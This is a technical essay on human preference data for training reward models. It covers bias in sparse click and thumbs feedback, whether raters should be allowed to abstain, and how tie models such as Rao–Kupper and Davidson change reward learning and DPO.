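On a five-point scale, a yes-or-no assessment supplies fewer equations than unknowns, so many solutions fit. Chen and colleagues then find the lowest and highest average ratings among those solutions. They tested this on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com that annotators had rated from 1 to 5. The average distance between the bounds fell from 2.05 points to 0.23, and the midpoint was off by 0.06 points on average. Asking whether the service had solved the problem gave narrower bounds than asking how it had handled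 the request in general.

The ratings were real judgments, but language models playing customers decided who would leave one. Among simulated customers with the same rating, the language model's assessment of the conversation had little bearing on who responded, with gaps of less than 4.5 percentage points. The link may be stronger among real customers. For example, someone who writes an angry message might be unusually likely to leave a rating, and the message could also lead the language model to mark the conversation as a failure. Chen and colleagues' sensitivity analysis allows for a link between assessment and response, and its bounds widen as the permitted link grows. Their comparison with Heckman's model is less informative, because they used the language model's assessment to predict response in that model, with no random incentive to serve as an instrument.

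### Learning from clicks and copies

The methods so far assume that some users express dissatisfaction. With signals such as copying a reply, a user can only do something or nothing, and doing nothing is not a "no". ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose for such data, divides users into four groups:

| Group | Likes the reply | Inclined to act | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
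| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

ImplicitRM trains one estimator for the probability that a user likes a reply and another for the probability that she is inclined to act. In each training step, it uses both to calculate how likely each uncopied reply is to belong to each of the last three groups. In the earlier example, 60% of users like a factual answer and 50% are inclined to copy it. If a user doesn't copy it, the chance that she liked it is 0.6 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or 43%. For a conversational reply that 90% like and 5% are inclined to copy, the chance is 90%.

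These probabilities become training labels. If q is the predicted probability that a user likes the reply, the method minimizes

− average of [ w log q + (1 − w) log(1 − q) ]

where w is 1 for a copied reply and, for an uncopied one, the chance that the user liked it anyway. An objective of the same form trains the estimator of the inclination to act. Wang and colleagues prove that the preference objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But calculating those probabilities requires the very preferences that the method is trying to learn.

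The log contains only the product of preference and propensity. A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% like the reply and half of those copy it, or that everyone likes it and 30% copy it. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls this kind of problem ill-defined for that reason. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, agree that separating the two is impossible in general. They prove that if both follow logistic curves, the data determine the two curves but not which is the preference and which is the propensity. ImplicitRM's objectives have the same symmetry, so swapping its two estimators would leave the fit to the log unchanged.

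The method also assumes that, for a given prompt and reply, whether users like the reply is unrelated to how inclined they are to act, and that anyone who copies a reply approves of it. The second assumption fails when someone copies a bad answer to show a colleague how wrong it is.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets by hiding some of the labels. They measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained:

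| Dataset | Treating no action as dislike | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

Most of the gain comes from not treating silence as dislike, and several older methods also avoid doing so. Ordinary inverse-propensity weighting still treated uncopied replies as disliked, and it explained only 6% on HelpSteer. The reward models were also used to train language models for safety. On a standard test, one of these language models gave safe responses 93% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 91% with the best alternative tested and 84% with the simplest reward model.

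The simulation leaves out the problem that ImplicitRM is supposed to solve. The simulated users' inclination to act depended only on whether they liked the reply, and the researchers hid positive labels at random, so a liked factual answer was as likely to keep its label as a liked conversational reply. Accuracy fell when the researchers froze the estimator of this inclination, which they take as evidence that the inclination varies between replies, but freezing it at the wrong constant would also reduce accuracy. A convincing test would compare real users' copying with what the same users reported when asked.

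### Reweighting thumbs by topic

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, work with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their software groups conversations into topics by the similarity of the prompts. The basic version of their method then calculates

estimate = sum over topics of (share of all conversations) × (share of positive ratings)

The model is hierarchical and Bayesian, so it estimates all topics together and pulls the figure for a topic with few ratings toward the overall average. This prevents three negative ratings from giving a rare topic a very poor estimate.

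The basic version assumes that within a topic, whether a user gives feedback is unrelated to whether the reply was good. Morandi and Viswanathan start from the premise that dissatisfied users respond more. Both can be true only if the whole difference comes from differences between topics, for instance because coding attracts both more bad replies and more ratings. That seems unlikely if people click because something has just gone wrong, since a user whose password reset failed would then be more likely to click than one whose reset worked. In the thumbs example, the basic version is the same calculation as weighting by topic, and it gives 47.3% instead of 70%.

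Their simulation confirms the problem. They took replies with quality scores from GPT-4, counted 62.5% of them as good, and, within each topic, made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive ratings | 26.2% | |
| Reweighting by topic | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Reweighting with assumed response rates | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

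In 50 repetitions with new random response rates, the interval from basic reweighting never contained the true value. The calculations also exclude the 49% of conversations that fit no topic, so a real company would know little about the quality of its unusual conversations.

Morandi and Viswanathan attribute the failure to having three unknowns but only two numbers for each topic, the same problem as in the thumbs log. Their improved version adds prior assumptions that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Its interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions but was typically 40 points wide.

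This success is partly due to the design of the test. The simulated response rates of satisfied users were spread evenly between 2% and 12%, so they averaged exactly the 7% assumed in the model. When the researchers removed the difference in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the improved version was off by 12.5 points, while the raw share of positive ratings was off by only 2.5 points.

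For a real product, they suggest setting the priors from the company's own counts, assuming that about half of all replies are good. In the thumbs example, 0.7% of replies got a thumbs-up, so the assumed response rate of satisfied users would be twice that, or 1.4%. The assumed κ would be 120 / 70, or 1.7. For the log as a whole, both figures imply that 50% of replies are good, as they would with any counts. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this is not circular because the priors are wide enough to allow for other levels of quality. The wide priors do make the interval reflect the uncertainty better, but its center still comes largely from the assumption that half of replies are good.

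The improved version is best understood as a sensitivity analysis that attaches a probability to each value of κ. A developer can get better evidence about κ by following up with a random sample of silent users. If she sampled 200 and all of them replied, the estimate of 70%, give or take 6 points, would put κ between about 3 and 5.5. This range doesn't account for sampling error in the original 190 ratings. She could then use it for later logs, as long as the feedback buttons and the people using them stayed much the same.

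## Should raters be allowed to abstain?

A developer who pays raters decides which answers the form accepts, so she can deal with some missing answers before collecting any data. If raters have to pick one of two replies, the data have no gaps, but some raters may choose without having an opinion. If raters can abstain, the remaining choices may be more reliable, but the people who abstain may differ from those who don't.

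### What rating forms have offered

An influential early experiment in learning from human preferences let raters abstain. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and asked in which one better things happened. Contractors could choose a clip, declare a tie or answer "can't tell". The researchers recorded a tie as an even split and left out any pair that a contractor couldn't compare. For the video games, they asked contractors to answer "can't tell" only if they were truly confused.

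The robot task of balancing a pendulum on a cart shows the difference between the two keys. The researchers expected many ties, when both pendulums had fallen, and many "can't tells", when the cart had left the screen. Whether a contractor could judge a pair depended on what the clips showed, so these abstentions were close to missing at random. The researchers saved some of the information by instructing contractors to prefer a visible upright pendulum to one they couldn't see.

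Meta didn't let raters abstain or declare a tie when it collected more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models. Raters had to pick a reply and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label covers both raters who thought the replies were nearly equal and raters who couldn't judge. Meta kept these answers as ordinary comparisons. Its reward models predicted them correctly only 52% to 55% of the time, compared with 65% to 94% for "significantly better". Accuracy near 50% could mean that raters were guessing, or that they had preferences the models couldn't predict. The label became more common as Meta's chat models improved, so its meaning mattered more over time.

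The chipmaker NVIDIA also ruled out ties. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave raters three degrees of preference for each reply, hoping that they would look harder for small differences if they couldn't declare a tie. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. Raters could also skip tasks they were unable to rate well. The researchers excluded the "neither" answers, and skipped tasks produced no answers to use.

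Ties still arose when the researchers combined the raters' scores. Three to five raters judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result. The result was zero for 22% of pairs, for instance because two raters slightly preferred one reply and a third slightly preferred the other. The researchers left these pairs out of training too. Such a zero means that raters disagreed, but we cannot tell from the form whether any of them thought the replies were equal.

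*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same seven options for a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons and removed every pair for which even one rater had chosen "neither". Although all raters had the same options, those from one vendor mostly gave clear verdicts, while those from another, who worked on languages other than English, tended to choose options near the middle. The researchers suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the second vendor's prompts were easier.

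Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, has a button for each model, a "tie" button and a "both are bad" button. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the last two as options for users who are unsure. But both record a judgment, so neither fits a visitor who can't tell which reply is correct. LMArena, which operates the site, still presents ties and pairs of inadequate replies as the alternatives to picking a winner.

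Published figures for ties on Arena are hard to compare. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports ties in 35% of votes between unrelated models, and notes that Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median of 11.4% across model pairs with many votes. The two studies selected votes differently, and the 35% figure may also include votes for "both are bad".

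Some software now records refusals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes asks users how a session is going, and choosing "Dismiss" counts as a response, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page. In a follow-up question, Claude Code asks whether Anthropic may look at the session's transcript, with separate answers for "No" and "Don't ask again", which distinguish users who decline once from those who don't want to be asked at all.

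Most companies disclose little about what they do. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. He adds that researchers have not studied well how subtle interface changes affect the people using the interface.

### Answers without opinions

The classic argument for letting people abstain comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same political questions at different times. On some questions, the answers changed so erratically that he concluded many people had no opinion and were choosing more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

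In the simplest version of Converse's model, some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else flips a coin. If a share s of people have an opinion on a yes-or-no question, the share who give the same answer twice is

s + (1 − s) / 2

because half of the coin-flippers repeat themselves by chance. If 70% of people repeat their answer, only 40% have an opinion.

When raters who have no opinion can't abstain and choose at random, they pull the comparison toward a tie. Suppose that 50 of 100 raters have an opinion, and 40 of them prefer reply A. If the other 50 choose at random, A gets about 65 votes and the learned reward gap is about 0.62, instead of the 1.39 it would be if they had abstained. The distortion is worse if the raters without an opinion share a habit. If all 50 choose the longer reply, and that is B, then B wins by 60 votes to 40.

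Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two sets of ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies to their own messages, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, both on scales of about 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair of similar items rated by the same person as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. A check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gave 55%, so the figure depends heavily on which pairs one counts.

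In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person had given inconsistent scores to identical replies to the same prompt. One rater gave a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes because they could see no plausible basis for a preference. They attributed another 14 to people forming a judgment on the spot from whichever considerations came to mind. The researchers chose these cases for being inconsistent, so it doesn't follow that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. PRISM also showed people several replies at once, so the rater may have given a 10 because another greeting was better.

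Wording affected people's scores in PluriHarms. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of people's scores for these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge", tracking how often they do, and not penalizing them for it. They did not test whether this would remove the inconsistent answers. It might not, because someone who scores a greeting at 10 one day and 100 another may feel able to judge it both times.

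### Removing inconsistent raters

If the form has no option to abstain, a developer can try to find the empty answers afterward. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how inconsistent each PluriHarms rater was on each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores

A ratio well below 1 means she gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means her scores vary as much within the theme as across random prompts.

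Consistency is an imperfect measure of a rater's care. Suppose that one prompt about self-harm comes from a worried parent and another asks for instructions. A rater who reads them closely might score them 5 and 95, while one who reacts only to the subject might score both 90. The careful rater would look less consistent.

Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. Keeping only the consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points compared with keeping everyone, but the abstract describes a shift the size of the full gap as the effect of filtering.

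The reported 18.6% of majority verdicts that flipped may combine two comparisons. The researchers simulated small panels by drawing five raters at a time for each prompt. According to their appendix, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms contains 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the two counts together make 28, or 18.7%.

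Filtering out inconsistent raters also creates a selection effect. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and her average harm score was −0.65, so the filter mostly removes lenient raters. The developer's own rule therefore makes their answers missing not at random. The resulting average is stricter, which is an improvement only if the lenient raters were careless.

Demographic checks would probably miss the change, because traits such as age, education and politics only weakly predicted who was inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

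### Abstaining to save effort

The psychologist Jon Krosnick made the main argument against "no opinion" options. In 1991 he applied the idea of satisficing to surveys. People who satisfice settle for an adequate answer to save the effort of finding the best one. He expected more satisficing when a question is hard and when people are less able or motivated to answer it. "I don't know" is a convenient answer for someone who has an opinion but would have to think to report it.

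In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues published nine experiments from three household surveys, comparing questions with and without a "no opinion" option. The option was most popular among people with less education, among those who put in little effort, and on questions late in the survey. It was also more popular when people answered in secret instead of aloud. That result fits both sides of the dispute, since a person answering in secret has less reason to work hard and less reason to invent an opinion.

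The researchers' strongest evidence comes from people who were not offered a "no opinion" option. If the option mainly attracted people with nothing to report, removing it should have added random answers and made opinions look less stable over time. The researchers found neither effect, which suggests that many who would have chosen "no opinion" had something meaningful to say.

Paid raters often work alone through a long series of similar questions, so they seem likely to satisfice, or settle for an acceptable answer that takes little effort. But while people answering a household survey have usually heard of the issues in it, a rater comparing two proofs in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics may have no view to report, however hard she tries.

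The *HelpSteer2-Preference* data seem to support forcing a choice, but chance could explain much of the result. Raters compared pairs of replies and also scored each reply separately for helpfulness. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, the comparisons still produced an overall preference 45.5% of the time. The researchers used only the three most similar comparison scores, which makes chance agreement more likely when there are more than three raters. If every rater picked at random which reply was slightly better, three raters would all agree 25% of the time. With four raters, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always would.

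Whether an abstention button helps depends on who presses it. Suppose that 20 of 100 raters have no opinion and choose at random if they must choose, 40 have a firm opinion, and 40 have an opinion but need some thought to report it. Of those with firm opinions, 75% prefer reply A. If raters are given a "cannot judge" button, all 20 without an opinion press it, and so do half of those who need to think.

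| Raters who need to think | True share for A | Forced choice | With "cannot judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% prefer A | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| 40% prefer A | 57.5% | 56% | 63.3% |

The true share is the share among the 80 raters who have an opinion. The button removes the error if the raters who need to think agree with everyone else, but makes the error about four times as large if most of them prefer B. Berinsky's work on "don't know" answers gives reason to expect such differences on at least some subjects.

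### How forced choices differ

Forcing a choice can also favor middling options. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), the marketing researchers Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson compared people who had to pick a product with people who could choose none. Compromise options, and options that were average in every respect, had a smaller relative share when people could choose none. Dhar and Simonson attribute this to people picking something safe when they are unsure but have to choose.

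The same thing could happen when raters compare AI replies. A rater may be torn between a reply that is fairly clear and fairly accurate and one that is brilliant in places and wrong in others. If raters usually pick the first, a reward model will learn to favor bland replies. Dhar and Simonson studied consumer choices, so this is a hypothesis about raters, but a developer could test it by letting a random half of its raters abstain.

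In the experiments in *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), some people had to choose between real goods, while others could pay a small cost to defer. People who could defer generally made more consistent choices. This is partly expected, because people who defer their hardest decisions leave easier ones for the researchers to check.

The result seems to conflict with Krosnick's, but the cost of abstaining may explain the difference. Answering "no opinion" in a survey is free and saves effort, so even people who have an opinion can choose it. Someone who pays to defer probably finds the choice difficult.

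### Paying for honest skips

Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou designed a payment rule for this problem in *Double or Nothing* (2015). The developer hides a few questions with known answers among the others and bases the rater's bonus on those. If the developer wants an answer only when the rater's confidence is above T, a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

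If a rater is right with probability p, answering multiplies her expected bonus by p / T. She therefore gains by answering when p is above T and by skipping when it is below. The name comes from T = 1/2, where each correct answer doubles the bonus. On a question with only two options, T has to be above 1/2, because a rater's best guess is at least 50% likely to be right.

With T = 3/4, three hidden questions and a starting bonus of 27 cents, the payments are:

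| Result on the hidden questions | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three correct | 64 cents |
| Two correct, one skipped | 48 cents |
| One correct, two skipped | 36 cents |
| Three skipped | 27 cents |
| Any wrong | 0 |

Answering multiplies the expected bonus by 1.2 for a rater who is 90% sure, but by 0.8 for one who is 60% sure, so the second rater should skip. If the developer paid for each correct answer instead, both would do best to answer. Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only one that gives raters the right incentive while paying just the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted hidden question wrong. In their early experiments with online workers, the rule reduced errors without raising costs.

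The rule also rewards effort, which partly answers Krosnick's objection. Suppose a rater is 60% sure at first glance and could become 90% sure by reading closely. Reading raises her expected bonus by 20% compared with skipping, or 5.4 cents if the question is hidden. But if only three questions in 30 are hidden, the gain averages about half a cent per question, which may not be worth her time. The calculation also assumes that she cares only about the average payment. A cautious rater would skip more often to avoid losing everything.

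A bigger problem is that preferences have no known right answers. The rule suits questions that do, such as whether a reply contains a factual error. For questions of taste or values, a developer could treat the majority's choice as the right answer, but a rater who knows that her opinion is unusual would earn more by skipping the question or predicting what other people think. The rule would keep minority views out of the data even though every rater was willing to answer.

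### What the form should record

A form can at least separate different kinds of answers, with buttons for "equally good", "both bad", "cannot judge" and "will not judge". The best evidence for separating the first two comes from Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% of votes to 23.3%, while the share of ties across all the pairs did not change. The increase also appeared among the same voters over time, so a change in who was voting does not fully explain it.

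Arena users' standards rose, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. If Arena had offered a single "no winner" button, its use would have risen, and an analyst might have wrongly concluded that the models were becoming harder to tell apart.

Rising standards can also shrink a dataset. Suppose three raters judge each pair and a developer removes any pair that any of them rejects, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. If each rater independently rejects 15.5% of pairs, the developer loses 40% of the dataset, or 55% if each rejects 23.3%. Real losses would probably be smaller because raters tend to reject the same pairs and because "neither is valid" is a harsher verdict than "both are bad".

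A form could let raters mark both replies as bad and then ask which is less bad, while keeping the other buttons. In the safety comparisons for *Llama 2*, Meta's raters picked a reply and separately recorded which replies were safe. Both were unsafe in 35% of the comparisons, but Meta still learned which one the rater preferred. On Arena, by contrast, a vote for "both are bad" replaces the choice, and the additional votes for it came from people who would previously have picked a winner.

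"Cannot judge" and "will not judge" call for different responses from the developer. A rater who doesn't know enough chemistry to compare two answers can pass the task to a chemist. If she finds a conversation about suicide too distressing to read, the developer may need to change how it assigns such work, since a different expert wouldn't solve the problem. With only a single "skip" button, the developer couldn't tell which problem it had.

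The log should also include every request shown, which side each reply was on, any preselected answer, how long the request stayed on the screen, and whether the rater skipped it or closed the window. These details help distinguish abstentions caused by difficult questions from those caused by tired raters. If many raters choose "cannot judge" on the same pair, the pair is probably hard. A rater who chooses it increasingly often during a shift, on pairs that others find easy, is probably saving effort.

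Developers also need to know when no request appeared. For example, Anthropic lets Claude Code's users turn the session survey off or set the probability that it appears. More detailed logs reduce privacy, however. The session survey stores no part of the conversation, so developers can use it to count dismissals but not to learn what kind of session led to them.

A developer can also check whether her raters' abstentions hide opinions. She could take a random sample of "cannot judge" answers, ask those raters which reply they lean toward, and ask again a few weeks later with the replies' positions swapped. If they pick the same reply about half the time, she has little reason to force a choice. If they pick the same reply 70% of the time, Converse's model implies that 40% of them had an opinion. That could be an overestimate, because a rater who always leans toward the longer reply would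 also be consistent.

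## What can a system learn from a tie or an "I don't know"?

When raters can declare a tie or abstain, some of their answers don't pick a winner. A developer can delete these answers, but a tie may show that two replies are about equally good, and an "I don't know" may show which questions are hard. To use these answers, the developer has to know what the rater meant.

### Four reasons for naming no winner

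Suppose a rater reads two birthday toasts and doesn't pick a winner. She may be indifferent, meaning she finds them equally good and would choose either one if it improved noticeably.

The difference may also be too small for her to notice. In 1956, the mathematician Duncan Luce gave the example of 401 cups of coffee, the first with one lump of sugar and each of the others with a hundredth of a lump more than the one before. Someone who prefers one lump to five can't taste the difference between neighboring cups, so she calls every neighboring pair a tie. If a tie meant that two cups were exactly equal to her, the first cup and the last, which has five lumps, would have to be equal too, but she prefers the first.

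The toasts may be incomparable to her, for instance because one is funny and the other is moving. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for this. The system can give the funny toast a better joke and ask her again. If she agrees that the toast has improved but still can't choose, she was not indifferent before, because if she had been, she would now prefer the funny toast.

Finally, she may not know enough to judge, perhaps because one of the toasts is in Portuguese and she can't read it.

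| Reason | What it implies about the reward gap | What would produce a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | It is zero | A noticeable improvement to either toast |
| Difference too small to see | It is small, in an unknown direction | A closer look or a larger difference |
| Incomparability | No single number describes it | A decision about how much humor matters |
| Ignorance | Nothing | A translation |

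### Adding ties to the reward scale

The Bradley–Terry model gives a tie no probability at all. Two older extensions do, and both suit indifference and small differences better than the other two cases. Write λ for the exponential of a reply's reward. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 is

P(A wins) = λ(A) / [ λ(A) + ν λ(B) ]

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) λ(A) λ(B) / { [ λ(A) + ν λ(B) ] × [ λ(B) + ν λ(A) ] }

and the Davidson model of 1970 is

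P(A wins) = λ(A) / [ λ(A) + λ(B) + 2ν √(λ(A) λ(B)) ]

P(tie) = 2ν √(λ(A) λ(B)) / [ λ(A) + λ(B) + 2ν √(λ(A) λ(B)) ]

In each model, a larger ν makes ties more common. Ties disappear at ν = 1 in the Rao–Kupper model and at ν = 0 in Davidson's. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives is below a threshold, which equals log ν on the reward scale. Davidson wanted ties to leave the ratio of A's wins to B's wins unchanged.

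Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set ν to 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and 1 in Davidson's, so that equally good replies tie half the time. Ties then become less likely as A's lead in reward grows:

| Reward gap | Tie (Rao–Kupper) | A wins (Rao–Kupper) | Tie (Davidson) | A wins (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
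| 1 | 42% | 48% | 47% | 39% |
| 2 | 25% | 71% | 39% | 53% |
| 3 | 11% | 87% | 30% | 67% |
| 4 | 5% | 95% | 21% | 78% |

A tie is therefore evidence about the size of the gap between two replies, but not about its direction. In the Rao–Kupper model, a tie is 4.4 times as likely between equal replies as between replies with a gap of 3, compared with only 1.7 times in Davidson's model. Ties also help to rank other replies. If A usually ties with B and beats C, B probably beats C too.

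The choice of model affects how much harm a developer does by ignoring ties. Suppose that the true gap is 1 and ν has the values above:

| Treatment of ties | Learned gap if Rao–Kupper is true | Learned gap if Davidson is true |
|---|---|---|
| Model them correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Drop them | 1.47 | 1 |
| Count half a vote for each reply | 0.77 | 0.5 |

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the shrinkage to 0.77. They consider raters who see a tie but have to pick a winner, and who then pick at random, which has the same effect on average as splitting the vote. If d is the true gap, the learned gap is

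d + log { [ 2ν + (1 + ν²) exp(−d) ] / [ 1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−d) ] }

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned gap is too small, by up to log [ (1 + ν²) / 2ν ], or 0.51 when ν = 3. Liu and colleagues propose correcting for this term when training on old datasets that didn't allow ties. The correction requires a guess at ν and assumes that people with no stated preference choose at random when forced. Krosnick's survey experiments give reason to doubt that assumption.

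Developers should not record ignorance as a tie in either model. Suppose 100 raters compare two proofs. Eighty can't follow the mathematics and answer "can't tell", 18 prefer A, and two prefer B. Among the raters who could judge, the log-odds of preferring A to B are 2.20. If the developer records the 80 abstentions as ties and fits Davidson's model with ν = 1, the estimated log-odds fall to 0.65. The system would then rate the proofs as similar in quality because most of the raters don't know the subject.

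A single scale of rewards can't represent incomparability either, but the votes may reveal it. Suppose raters compare the funny toast with a version that has a better joke, and 71% prefer the new version while 25% call it a tie. In the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3, the two versions' rewards then differ by 2. The moving toast's reward must differ from at least one of theirs by 1 or more, so at most 42% of raters should call that comparison a tie. If half of the raters name no winner when they compare the moving toast with each version, no set of rewards fits all the votes.

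### Ties in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. It uses the change in a reply's probability as its reward:

reward = β log [ probability after training / probability before training ] + a constant for the prompt

Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares two replies to the same prompt and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to raise the winner's reward relative to the loser's. A tied pair has no winner, so developers usually discard it. Chen and colleagues note that when Meta applied DPO to its Llama 3 models, it kept only pairs in which raters had called one reply better or significantly better.

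Three research groups extended DPO to ties in the autumn of 2024. They use a preference model that allows ties, and training maximizes the probability of the recorded outcome, whether a win or a tie. A tie therefore pulls the two responses' rewards together, regardless of which is higher.

Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarization. For translation, they had a language model produce 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO has to treat one member of a tied pair as the winner, and adding tied pairs to the training data made the model's translations worse at almost every level of drift from the starting model. Adding them did not make translations worse under the versions of DPO based on Rao–Kupper and Davidson,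 which reached about the same quality as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, with less drift.

The smaller drift makes sense because, if people are evenly split between two replies, the reward gap is zero and ideal training leaves the starting odds unchanged for any β. Training only on clear pairs doesn't teach a model to keep those odds fixed. When Chen and colleagues applied the Rao–Kupper rule to the rewards from such a model to classify new pairs, they identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. With ties included in training, they identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties.

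These ties came from a machine's scores, and Liu and colleagues likewise relied on language models to label theirs. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, also used human votes from Chatbot Arena. Their method, called TODO, is DPO with a Rao–Kupper threshold. They measured how often a trained model predicted which reply had won:

| Training data | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| Replies scored by GPT-4, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
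| Replies scored by GPT-4, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Human votes, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Human votes, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Ties lowered DPO's accuracy on both kinds of data. They raised TODO's accuracy on human votes by 1.7 percentage points but lowered it on GPT-4's scores. If the test on human votes contained 1,500 pairs, as the one on GPT-4's scores did, the gain is about 25 more correct predictions, which could easily be partly luck.

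On six general benchmarks, one model trained with TODO averaged 71.0% without ties in the data, 71.2% with 20% ties and 67.4% with 30%. Another stayed between 70.9% and 71.1% throughout. TODO also beat DPO on these benchmarks when the data had no ties. Any such advantage must come from TODO's threshold, which makes training require a wider gap between winner and loser. The experiments support modeling ties over forcing them into wins and losses, but they give only weak evidence that including ties produces a better model than dropping them.

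### Does a draw mean that two chatbots are equally good?

Chatbot Arena combines visitors' votes into a rating for each model, and two studies of these votes seem to disagree about draws. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws depend mostly on the question. They tested four rating systems on about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets, in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws. Each system predicts a vote from the two models' current ratings, then updates those ratings, normally moving them closer together after a draw.

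When the researchers left the ratings unchanged after draws, predictions of all outcomes, including draws, became more accurate by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. In one dataset, the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry system rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between two models' ratings had almost no relation to draws, except that draws were 4% to 11% less likely when the gap was widest.

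*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a much stronger link with closeness. It covers 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 votes that named a winner. The tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the margin by which the stronger model won. The median tie rate of 11.4% rose to 21.1% among close pairs, in which the stronger model won at most 60% of the decisive votes. (There were only about six close pairs.)

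One study looks at single votes and the other at pairs of models, but this difference can't fully explain the conflict. Averaging over hundreds of votes reduces noise, so tie rates can correlate strongly with margins across pairs even if single votes are hard to predict. But Tang and colleagues also averaged when they sorted votes into large groups by rating distance and compared the groups' draw rates. If close models had drawn nearly twice as often as others in their data, those rates should have shown it.

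A more likely explanation is that the models in the larger study were closer together. In the dataset that Tang and colleagues used to study rating distance, the ratings picked the winner of a decisive vote only about 61% of the time. In the other study, the stronger model of the median pair won 82% of decisive votes. Suppose that equally good models draw 35% of the time. Both tie models then predict draws in about 34% of votes when the stronger model wins 61% of decisive votes, and in 30% to 32% when it wins 75%. The relationship should therefore be almost flat for most pairs in the larger study, with a small drop at the widest distances, which is roughly what the researchers found. (Ratings are imperfect predictors, so the true share may be somewhat above 61%.)

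A wider range of gaps should produce a clearer relationship, though it may not be as steep as in the 34 pairs. If equal models tie 21% of the time, the tie models predict a tie rate of 14% to 17% for the median pair, compared with the observed 11.4%.

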